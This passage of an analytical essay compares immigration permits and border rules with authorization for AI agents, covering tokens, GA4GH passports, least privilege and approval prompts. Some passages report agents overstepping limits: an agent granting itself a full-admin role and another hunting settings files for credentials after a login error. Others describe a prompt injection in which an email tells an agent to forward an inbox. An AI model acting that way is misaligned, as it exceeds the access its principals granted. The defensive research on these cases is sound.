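| Conditions | What the person may do meanwhile | Limits on price, product or quantity | Close, where software can check them |
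| Extension or change of status | Whether to allow more time or another category | A new token | Easy to obtain, often without a review |
| Record of standing | Whether the person still qualifies | Often nothing | Patchy at borders too |
| Revocation | Whether to end the permission early | Cancelling a token, an approval or an account | Several acts under one name |

A passport connects a person to a state that vouches for their identity, whereas an agent's identifier usually connects it to a place in somebody's computer system. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads (running programs) rather than users. Under SPIFFE, one of the standards it describes, the lab's agent might hold a signed certificate with a name like `spiffe://university.example/procurement`. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly treats an agent that calls outside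 services as essentially a client application. Such identifiers let the university tell its programs apart, but the supplier also needs to know whose agent is placing the order.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that national digital identity schemes verify the principal, and that Singapore, Vietnam and the European Union also cover organisations. None of the schemes in force extends to AI agents yet, though a draft law in Vietnam would let officials link a piece of software to its owner or lawful manager.

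Registering the software involves nothing like a consulate's assessment of whether a traveller qualifies for entry. People can already carry proofs that others can check without contacting the issuer, such as mobile driving licences. *Law at the Speed of AI* found no scheme in which an agent carries such a proof from one organisation to another. The proof would need to show that the agent is the manager's, that it is acting within the authority she gave it, and that she was entitled to supply the data it uses. Even then, the supplier would not know whether the agent buys sensibly.

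Admitting an agent involves issuing a token and then checking each request. The host country decides whom to admit at a border, but in the OAuth procedure the approval comes from the manager, who is the agent's own principal. The supplier keeps its power mainly by choosing which scopes to offer and by applying its own rules to the customer's account.

A scope corresponds only partly to a status. Student status carries a set of rights and duties defined in advance, while the scope `orders:create` allows one kind of request. A role such as "buyer" is closer to a status. Surapani and colleagues describe role-based access control as a model that assigns permissions to roles, so the agent would receive whatever permissions the supplier had given buyers.

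The authorised stay has the closest counterpart, which is the token's lifetime. If the token expires at 11:00, the supplier's server can refuse a request at 11:01 without having to locate the agent. A refresh token is somewhat like a ten-year visa that allows many short visits. But a border officer examines the traveller again at each visit, whereas an authorization server may issue the next token without any check on what the agent did with the last one. Similarly, when someone applies to change category, USCIS asks whether they kept to the terms of the old status, but the manager can approve ordering rights in seconds without anyone reviewing how the agent used its reading rights.

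Conditions can work better for agents than for people, because software can refuse an order over the limit before it goes through, while immigration authorities usually learn about unauthorised work afterwards, if at all. This advantage disappears when the condition requires judgment, since "buy only what the lab needs" is as hard for a program to enforce as "do not live here through frequent visits" is for an officer.

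### How much does one token combine?

These matches suggest that an ordinary token combines entry, status and length of stay, which is largely true of the credential itself. When a token is a signed text, one signature covers the recipient, the scope and the expiry time. If the university wants to narrow the scope at 10:30, the authorization server has to issue another token because it can't amend the one the agent already holds. If the token is a random string, the server can change the record it refers to.

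The decisions behind the token are more separate. One party registered the software, the manager approved the scope, and the supplier applies its own rules about unpaid bills. Combining them in one token also causes little trouble when the token lasts an hour, because any change takes effect with the next one. It is a much bigger problem in a key that works for a year.

Some newer designs combine even more layers. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential that a registry issues to an agent. The sample passport lists the agent's identifier, its status ("status: active"), capabilities such as reading files and charging payments, and limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. Software intercepts every tool call before it runs, verifies the signature and refuses any call the passport doesn't permit. So a single document can contain all the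 layers and still support a strict check of each action.

But a signed document can't record what happens after it is signed. Suppose the agent has spent $23,000 today and tries to spend another $4,000. The payment is below the limit per transaction, but it would bring the day's total to $27,000, which is over the daily limit. To refuse it, the system needs a running total kept outside the document. The "active" status can also go out of date. The signature proves that the registry wrote the word, but only a fresh passport or a query to the registry can show that it is still true.

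This running information is the "record of standing" in the table. For the procurement agent, it would include whether the manager still works at the university, whether anyone has suspended the agent and how much it has spent. Ordinary tokens contain none of this. American authorities keep a running record of compliance for students but for few other visitors, so the gap is not unique to agents. Standing may not be the layer agents lack most often, since the pipette example also lacks advance assessment. But it is probably the more serious gap, because the facts can change while the agent is working.

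Employment may be a better model for this layer. UT Austin's *Do Our Agents Need Identities?* asks whether an agent that does an employee's job should be governed like one. Each university employee has an Enterprise ID that controls their system access, permissions and place in the organisation chart, and the personnel system tracks them "from hire to retire". If an agent had a similar record, somebody would be responsible for updating it, but the supplier can't see the university's personnel system.

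Standards are starting to deal with the agent or user behind a set of tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a security tool request that an authorization server revoke access by naming the subject rather than a particular token. This would help the university report that an agent had lost its standing, but somebody would first have to notice the loss.

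### Passports and visas for genetic data

Genetics researchers already use a permission system that has "passports" and "visas" and separates several things that an ordinary token combines. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic and health data, approved the system in 2019.

Suppose a researcher at Stanford needs genomes that donors have allowed scientists to use only for certain purposes. A data access committee decides who may use them. The data may be stored on a cloud run by another organisation, and Stanford is best placed to know whether the researcher still works there. The organisation running the cloud has to bring together the donors' conditions, the committee's decision and the researcher's employment status before it opens the files.

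*GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a visa is a signed statement about a researcher and a passport is a bundle of visas. It describes five types of visa.

| Visa type | What it records | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| ControlledAccessGrants | Permission to use a particular dataset | A data access committee |
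| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | Acceptance of specified terms | The researcher, through an institution |
| ResearcherStatus | Recognition as a genuine researcher | The home institution |
| AffiliationAndRole | A position, such as faculty member | The home institution |
| LinkedIdentities | That several accounts belong to one person | An organisation that has checked the accounts |

Only the first of the five types resembles a visa in a passport. The other four are like the supporting papers an applicant would bring to a consulate, such as a letter from an employer. "Visa" is therefore a rather poor name for the whole set, and a newcomer who takes it to mean permission to enter will misunderstand those four.

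The division of labour is much closer to the one at a border. A committee records its approval in a database, and a visa issuer signs a statement of that approval. A broker then logs the researcher in and collects their visas. A service called a clearinghouse makes the final decision and controls access to the data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a broker, and NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* explains that this broker only authenticates researchers and leaves approval to the repository or the committee.

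Each visa gives the organisation that made the statement, the date of the statement and an expiry time. It can also show whether the statement came from, for instance, a committee, an official who can bind the institution, or only the researcher. A visa may have conditions, which make it valid only if the passport also contains certain other visas. A clearinghouse that can't process conditions must ignore any visa that has them, so this limitation leads to a refusal rather than unintended access.

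GA4GH gives an example with a Stanford faculty member and two datasets, 710 and 432. The visa for dataset 710 has no conditions, because the system behind it checks the researcher's affiliation separately and withdraws the visa if the affiliation ends. Dataset 432 has no such check, so its visa counts only alongside a valid AffiliationAndRole visa showing a faculty post at Stanford's medical school. That second visa must come from Stanford, and either a signing official or the university's information system must have confirmed the post.

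When the researcher asks for dataset 432, the clearinghouse checks the signatures and expiry times and ignores visas it doesn't need. It must have reason to trust the broker, the issuer and the organisation that made each statement. If the visas use different account names, it looks for a LinkedIdentities visa that connects them. It then tests the condition and works out how long access may last. If any requirement isn't met, it refuses access.

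For the time limit, let *t* be the present time and *d* the length of access the researcher wants. For each visa *i* that the decision relies on, let *eᵢ* be its expiry time and *aᵢ* the time when the source made the statement. The clearinghouse can also set *m*, the greatest age it will accept for a statement. One of the two methods GA4GH allows then requires, for every such visa,

*t* + *d* < min(*eᵢ*, *aᵢ* + *m*).

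The visa that expires first therefore sets the limit. In the example, the visa for dataset 432 expires at 13:20 on 8 February 2020, and the affiliation visa about eleven hours later. If the researcher makes a request at noon on 1 February, five days of access would be approved, provided *m* is long enough, but eight days would not. The committee gave its approval in February 2019, so a clearinghouse with an *m* of 180 days would refuse both requests, even though the visa itself was only about a week old.

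An ordinary token has one issuer and one expiry time, so the cloud would have to rely on that issuer to have checked everything else. With separate visas, the cloud can check that a committee approved the use, that Stanford vouches for the researcher, and how old each statement is. The affiliation visa serves as a record of the researcher's standing. If the researcher leaves and Stanford stops issuing that visa, the permission for dataset 432 stops working when the last affiliation visa expires, without any action from the committee.

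A visa can still be out of date. The affiliation visa in the example lasts about two weeks, so a researcher who left Stanford the day after it was signed could keep using it for most of that time. CINECA's *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing* recommends checking the affiliation each time the researcher logs in to the cloud. GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile* lets issuers provide the main type of visa token without any way to revoke it. With another type, the clearinghouse must confirm that a token more than an hour old is still valid, but GA4GH proposes to drop that type.

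The separation also causes practical problems. According to GA4GH's *Passports that scale* (2025), passports can grow too large to fit in the header of a web request, and organisations have to set up complex trust relationships. Voisin and colleagues had already acknowledged that the standard doesn't specify which brokers and issuers a clearinghouse should trust. Some implementers have put layers back together. For example, GA4GH's registry of custom visas includes one from the NIH that combines several dataset approvals.

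Even so, the system works. By 2021, the European Genome-phenome Archive was delivering visas on behalf of 1,349 committees, and ELIXIR, a European research network, had 32 production or test services that used passports. The system's designers separated the layers because different institutions held the relevant facts, which is also a large part of why border regimes separate them. The system's record is good evidence for the design, though so far it comes from human researchers.

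At GA4GH's April 2026 meeting, *Passports for… data and people and agents, oh my!* (2026) asked whether AI agents should have passports, and *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* (2026) listed them as a possible part of the next version, along with smaller tokens for specific tasks. GA4GH's summary of the meeting announces a new group on AI but reports no decision on agent passports. For now, NIH grants access to individuals and forbids them to share credentials, so a researcher who gave an agent her login would probably break the rules.

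The lab's purchasing could work the same way. The university would issue one statement that the manager is an authorised buyer and another that the agent may order plastic consumables for her, with the second valid only alongside the first. If she lost her buying rights, the university would stop renewing the first statement, and the supplier would refuse the agent's orders soon afterwards, when the last one expired. Ibrahim and Li's system would refuse them immediately, but only where it can consult the university's permission records. Separate statements would work even for a supplier that can't see those records. For pipette tips, a short-lived ordinary token is probably enough. For controlled chemicals, the supplier might well want to see who vouched for the buyer, and when.

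## Should rights attach to a category of agent or to a task?

A traveller's status and a supplier's "buyer" role both attach rights to a category. Border officials could hardly write separate terms for millions of people, and a category lets schools, employers and students know in advance what a student may do. But software can check every request against much narrower terms, so an agent could instead hold permission for only one job.

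Security engineers have long preferred narrow grants under the name of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The question has become urgent with agents. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. (Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.)

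### Three ways to write the same permission

Role-based authorization attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people or agents to it. Attribute-based authorization uses rules about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. Task-based authorization lists the permissions one job needs. If the lab manager wants ten boxes of pipette tips, the agent's permissions might look like this.

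| | Role | Attributes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read the catalogue, place and cancel orders, change delivery addresses | Order plastic consumables from approved suppliers while the manager holds buying rights | Place one order for ten boxes of a named tip, delivered to the lab |
| Spending limit | £500 per order, the same for every buyer | £500 per order and £2,000 per month for this lab | £180 for the whole job |
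| Acetone for £160 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| More tips the next day for £150 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The role is the easiest to manage, because the supplier defines it once and the university only has to decide who belongs in it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends least-privilege roles, and a well-chosen role is better than a borrowed password. But Ibrahim and Li note that roles can't capture changing conditions such as the time or the device in use. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, so it holds all of them during every task.

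Making the roles or scopes smaller helps only up to a point. With four spending bands, five product groups and six suppliers, the university would need 120 roles or scopes to cover every combination. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that some limits don't exist until the job is under way. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, nobody can write the amount into a scope in advance.

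Attribute rules avoid the multiplication because each condition appears only once. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends conditions of this kind, with limits that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data. The spending rule in the table needs two tests. If *p* is the price of the new order and *S* is what the lab has already spent this month, the system allows the order only if

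*p* ≤ 500 and *S* + *p* ≤ 2,000.

The second test deals with the earlier problem of many small orders, because four orders of £480 would pass and the fifth would fail. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never did when it had one.

Even good attribute rules can permit actions that no user requested. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that caps an agent's payments at $500. If a user says "pay $100", the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. They call the cap "access control", a standing limit that an administrator sets for all tasks, and use "authorization" only for what a user delegates on a particular occasion.

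So the university can base permissions on both category and task. The role or the attribute rules can set the most an agent may do, and each job can receive a smaller permission within that limit. Noyan proposes a version of this, with a limit for each role, a classifier that narrows the tools to suit the task, and a ban on certain combinations of tools.

Whoever grants a task permission must also decide how narrow to make it. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the need for a tool at each step, the details of the request, the data that comes back, and the authority passed to helper agents. For the pipette tips, the university could hide the cancellation tool, fix the product and price, and remove other labs' discounts from the results. The table covers only some of these limits.

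### What narrow permissions prevent

Agents don't use only the access they need, so a broad permission can do harm even when nobody attacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes that coding agent, describes a case from the company's own offices. Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automatic check stopped it.

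Many developers would have to add such a check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent gets but don't authorize each call by default.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any that doesn't match one.

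In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages to that name only. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the attempt.

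The to-do list and the planted instruction are hard to tell apart because both arrive in emails and both require more permissions. Progent uses a logic program to check whether each change to the rules narrows or expands what the agent may do. Narrowing takes effect immediately, while an expansion needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

Shi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on two benchmarks and compared it with the same agent without a defence. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

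In a comparison that bears directly on categories, a simpler defence let a model pick the tools for a task but did not check how the agent used them. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it had to allow or remove each tool as a whole.

The 39.9% starting point is now out of date for some models. Even in these experiments, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, the average success rate was 0.09% for its latest models without extra safeguards, but 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. For the most resistant models, narrow permissions may now protect more against an agent's own excesses, like the billing role, than against planted instructions. The Progent experiments didn't measure those excesses.

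They also left out agents that work by clicking on a screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that detailed permissions suit tools with clear definitions but are a poor fit for agents that use a browser or a phone. A click at a certain spot might open a catalogue or buy a centrifuge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that a malicious tool result may lead the system to relax them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a call can also be within the rules even though the information behind it is out of date.

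Sharma and colleagues tie permission to the task more tightly, and don't trust the agent at all. Their system, PAuth, sends the user's task to every service involved, and each service works out for itself which request to expect. Suppose a user tells an agent to find the cheapest item under $80, buy one and pay the shop by bank transfer. The instruction doesn't state the exact payment, so the bank checks signed records from the shop showing that the item was the cheapest, was within the budget and was added to the basket, and that the total matches the payment. If any of these is missing or wrong, the bank asks the user.

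The test used 100 tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping the budget check. PAuth blocked all 634. An ordinary OAuth scope would have allowed every request that used the right tool with the wrong details. When the instructions were fully specified, all 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. With the original wording, only 71 did, because the other 29 left something out, such as which channels a new colleague should join.

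These results are excellent, but they depend on demanding assumptions. Every service must run a language model that translates the task correctly, and the user must review each task carefully before submitting it. The researchers also wrote the 634 requests themselves instead of letting attackers try to defeat the system. "Stopped" here means that a person received a question, so the protection depends on that person answering correctly.

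CaMeL, another well-known defence, splits the work between two models. According to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), one model plans from the user's trusted request and the other extracts data from untrusted text, so the untrusted text can't change the plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues object that the planning model can still make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues see CaMeL as a complement to PAuth, because CaMeL controls where information may flow in general, not what the user delegated in a particular case.

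### Who works out what a task needs?

Somebody or something, most obviously a language model, has to translate "reorder the tips" into a list of permissions. Zhu and colleagues tested language models on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared them with their own program, MiniScope, which arranges an application's existing scopes into a hierarchy and calculates the least permissive set that covers a plan. The commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' errors gave the agent more access than the plan required.

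People who set up real products make the same error. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32, and the extra operations included changing and deleting emails.

MiniScope's calculation adds only 1–6% to the time a request takes. But Zhu and colleagues tested it on requests written by a language model, and measured the size of the permissions but not how many attacks they stopped. MiniScope also doesn't prevent misuse within a scope, so an agent allowed to send Slack messages can send them to anyone.

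There may not even be one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues never discuss whether their answer is unique. Suppose the agent needs to know whether the lab has already ordered tips. It could read all the lab's invoices or all its emails from the supplier. Either would be enough and neither includes the other, so which counts as less access depends on whether the manager would rather expose prices or correspondence. A program can calculate an answer only after somebody has rated how bad each exposure would be.

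Another approach is to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share in a series of scenarios. Their model predicted these decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had no earlier decisions by the same person.

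But what people grant isn't a good guide to what a task needs. Nobody in the study gave appropriate permissions throughout, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat these mistakes. The study also covered imagined data sharing, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would let an agent spend money.

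### Approving without reading

All of these systems eventually ask a person for a decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the figure had reached 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and, at one point, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic alternative. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline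 within sessions.

Approval habits also change over months. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. They may have learned when to trust the agent, but interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep the work moving. The usage figures can't separate these explanations.

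The prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

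Finer scopes can make this worse because they create more occasions to ask. Suppose a fraction *q* of harmful actions triggers a prompt, and a person who has already answered *n* prompts catches a fraction *r*(*n*) of those. The prompts then stop

*q* × *r*(*n*)

of the harmful actions. A fairly broad scope might catch half of them with a prompt early in a session, when people refuse about 17%, so it would stop 8.5%. A very fine scope might produce a prompt for every harmful action, but only after 50 routine ones, when people refuse about 5%. It would stop 5%. The values of *q* are invented, but they show how a stricter rule can give weaker protection if it relies on the same tired person.

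Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse for this reason. Even so, their simulated Gmail users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Asking users less often isn't enough by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a policy that required approval only for amounts and new payees, and attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions the policy allowed without approval.

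It is better to ask people about something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans will have been turned down over design rather than safety, but people are at least reading them. The lab manager can assess a plan like "order ten boxes of these tips for at most £180" in seconds. Once she approves it, ordinary code can enforce it without asking her about each step.

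*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people set boundaries while an agent works. It offers choices such as allowing searches only within the sales folder, where other software offers "always allow" for the whole tool. It then asks again only if the agent tries to cross that boundary. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these bounded permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the comparison system, and 15 preferred the new system. On recorded tool use, the new system let through 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. The study was small, and it is unknown whether people would still choose their boundaries carefully after a year.

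Companies have also begun to remove the person from most decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%, but the sandbox protects users only if they set it up correctly. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic classifier the default for most individual and team users. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

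An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic found that it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Li and colleagues object that such classifiers are opaque and can decide the same case differently, so they shouldn't be the only safeguard for critical actions. For a £180 order, a fixed limit is simpler and more reliable than a classifier.

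### Permits tied to one employer

Many work permits are also narrow. They name a single employer, and a worker who leaves that employer can lose the right to stay. Governments like this arrangement because they can check that a real job exists and hold a known company responsible.

Most employees can respond to unpaid overtime or a withheld wage by threatening to leave. A worker whose visa is tied to the job may have to give up a home and a country as well, and the employer knows this. The employer can therefore pay less than it would have to pay someone who was free to change jobs.

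A 2011 reform in the United Arab Emirates made it possible to measure the effect. Migrants whose contracts ended had generally needed their old employer's consent to move to another firm without first leaving the country. The reform removed this requirement for workers who had completed their contracts. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that the earnings of migrants already in the country rose. Firms also kept more of their workers, because fewer went home. But firms wanted fewer new recruits from abroad and paid them less, so the reform harmed people who had yet to arrive.

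The European Union revised its Single Permit Directive in 2024 to let workers change employer while their permit is valid. The directive covers permits that combine residence and work, and member states had until May 2026 to apply the revision. A state can require workers to notify the authorities of a change, and the authorities then have 45 days to object. It can also make workers stay with their first employer for up to six months, unless that employer seriously breaches the contract. Workers who lose their jobs can keep the permit through at least three months of unemployment, or six if they have held it for more than two years. Those who have suffered particularly exploitative conditions get three more months.

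The directive moves the permit away from one job and towards a category of worker, while good practice for agents is moving towards permission for a single task. Both can be right, because being tied to one job harms workers in ways that don't apply to the procurement agent. The agent earns no wage that a tie could push down, and it has no better offers to turn down. If its permission covers one order of pipette tips and then ends, it loses nothing comparable to a worker's livelihood.

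The lab, however, can lose bargaining power. Suppose the supplier accepts orders only from one company's agents, or the lab's spending rules and approvals exist only in that company's system. If the company doubles its price, the manager must pay or set everything up again elsewhere. This is a milder version of the tied worker's problem, and it has a similar remedy. The lab could have the right to transfer its permissions to another company's agent after notifying the supplier, which would have a short time to check the new agent. The lab could then change companies without losing its permissions, which would stay tied to the lab and the task to limit damage.

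Tying an agent tightly to a task can also cause problems. If the named tips are out of stock and the permission doesn't cover an identical product from another brand, a well-behaved agent reports this and waits, which might delay an experiment. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents doing more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, and agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. Anthropic recorded a case in which an agent began searching settings files for other credentials after a login error.

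People also look for ways around restrictions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. A worker who runs away from an abusive employer may likewise end up working without a permit, outside the rules meant to protect them. For the lab, a permission to buy "these tips or an equivalent, for at most £180" is slightly looser than one that names a single product, but probably safer, because the manager is less likely to give up and hand over her password.

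## Should a permission end on a date or when its conditions fail?

A permission to place one order ends once the order is placed. Most permissions have to last longer, and somebody must decide whether they end on a date chosen at the start or when a condition fails. A condition such as "while the manager works here" could remain true for any length of time. The United States spent much of 2026 in court over which approach to use for foreign students.

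### Students without an end date

Students on F visas may stay for "duration of status", meaning as long as they keep to their programme. Exchange visitors on J visas have the same terms, and foreign journalists on I visas have similar terms tied to their assignment.

The US government has switched between fixed periods and duration of status before. From 1973 to 1979 it admitted students for a year at a time and made them apply for each further year. According to the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 proposal, *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay*, officials gave this up because there were so many students that they were constantly processing extensions, and they expected duration of status to save money and staff. In 1981 they went back to fixed periods, citing doubtful control over students and poor records. Two years later they restored duration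 of status, with stricter reporting by schools. Since 1991, school officials have been able to extend a student's programme themselves for a compelling academic or medical reason.

In 2020 DHS proposed a return to fixed dates. It withdrew the proposal in 2021 and made a new one in August 2025. It published the final rule, *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay* (2026), on 17 July 2026, to take effect on 15 September.

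Suppose a woman starts a six-year doctorate in September 2027. Under duration of status, her university reports on her through SEVIS, and no immigration officer has to decide anything about her stay until she finishes. The new rule would have limited her admission to four years. To stay longer, she would have needed a recommendation from her university in 2031 and then a decision from USCIS. According to NAFSA's *DHS Final Rule on Duration of Status Will Go Into Effect* (2026), she would have had to send a form and a fee, give fingerprints and perhaps attend an interview. Or she could have left the country and asked a border officer for a new end date, if her visa was still valid.

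The four-year limit applied to each admission, not to her total time as a student, so she could have finished her doctorate if officials agreed. If they refused, she would have had to leave with two years of work unfinished. The rule also cut the time students have to leave after finishing from 60 days to 30, limited journalists to 240 days at a time, and barred graduate students from changing their field of study partway through a programme.

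### The government's reasons and the court's

DHS's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule to End Foreign Student Visa Abuse* (2026) called duration of status a loophole. DHS said thousands of people had become "forever students" who kept enrolling in courses to avoid going home. Requiring students to apply for extensions would move oversight from university staff to federal officials, who could run background checks and look for fraud. In its proposal, DHS had also argued that fixed dates for students would not be unusual because most other temporary visitors already have them.

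National security was the other main reason. A comment on the proposal by the Center for Immigration Studies (2025), a think tank that favours lower immigration, quotes the department's argument that foreign adversaries had used student visas for espionage and that officers had too few chances to vet students directly. Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule* reported that the government later told the court the rule was critical for national security.

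A fixed date also has a legal effect that a condition lacks. "Unlawful presence" is time in the country that can later count against a person who wants to return. The law firm Fragomen explains that most visitors start accumulating it when their authorised stay ends. Students admitted for duration of status start only after USCIS formally finds a violation or an immigration judge orders them to leave. A student who drops out may therefore accumulate none for years if no official reviews the case.

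DHS estimated that its proposal would have cost about $390 million a year over ten years, with Americans and American institutions paying $86–88 million of that. NAFSA, an association of international educators, noted that the department expected schools to spend $93.3 million on training and adaptation in the first year.

NAFSA, other education groups and several unions sued in August. On 14 September, the day before the rule was to take effect, Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal court in Boston postponed it nationwide. Harvard Magazine's *Court Blocks International Student Visa Rule* (2026) reports that he wrote that the security argument "borders on the absurd", because it relied on a few anecdotes about incidents that the rule would not have prevented. He also faulted how DHS handled 22,000 public comments, some of which had suggested reasonable alternatives.

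On 16 November he vacated (cancelled) the rule. His main objection on fraud, quoted in Connolly and Rose's *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (2026), was that DHS had not adequately explained how a discretionary decision, made after a student had spent four years in the country, would do much to root out fraud. DHS had also not shown that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks of abandoning the existing system. The Presidents' Alliance's *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Coalition Challenging Rule* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs, adds that DHS never seriously considered improving SEVIS instead.

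The judge struck down the limits on academic choices because he found that Congress had never given DHS such broad authority to undermine the student visa, according to *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* (Gibson, 2026). The fixed dates, by contrast, failed mainly because DHS had not given good reasons or followed proper procedure. In September he had written that courts do not exist to save the government from unwise decisions. So DHS might still be able to introduce fixed dates if it made a better case for them.

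The government appealed against the September postponement on 30 September, and on 13 November the appeals court agreed to put that appeal on hold. NAFSA expects the final judgment to make that appeal pointless, but the government can appeal against the judgment itself. Federal appeal rules give it 60 days to do so, until 15 January 2027. As of 18 November, The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) listed it as unknown whether DHS would appeal or ask to have the judgment suspended. Duration of status stays in force in the meantime.

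The judge was right that a check in the fourth year is a poor way to catch fraud. A person who enrolled at a sham college in September and started working illegally in October would have had years before anyone checked, while a school's report could reveal the problem within a term. The rule would also have required the most paperwork from doctoral students, whose programmes take longer than four years for ordinary reasons.

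The department had a better point about the forever students. Someone who completes one course after another may satisfy every condition of the status, and SEVIS will correctly show an enrolled student each term. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because the condition no longer serves its purpose. With an end date, someone has to review the case afresh, including things nobody thought to write into the conditions. The school also has a conflict of interest in judging whether a student should stay, because it collects the fees.

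### Checking that the reasons still hold

The expiry time in an agent's token works like a fixed end date on a permit. The counterpart to duration of status is a system that keeps checking whether the reasons for a permission still hold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes such a system in detail.

The principal begins by setting a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. The system then looks at the evidence that the agent can be trusted, such as test results. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and also applies to the present situation. For example, a test of a trading agent may be genuine and recent but come from a calm market, so it tells nobody how the agent behaves in a crash. If *Xₜ* is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, a piece of evidence *e* counts when

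Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*)

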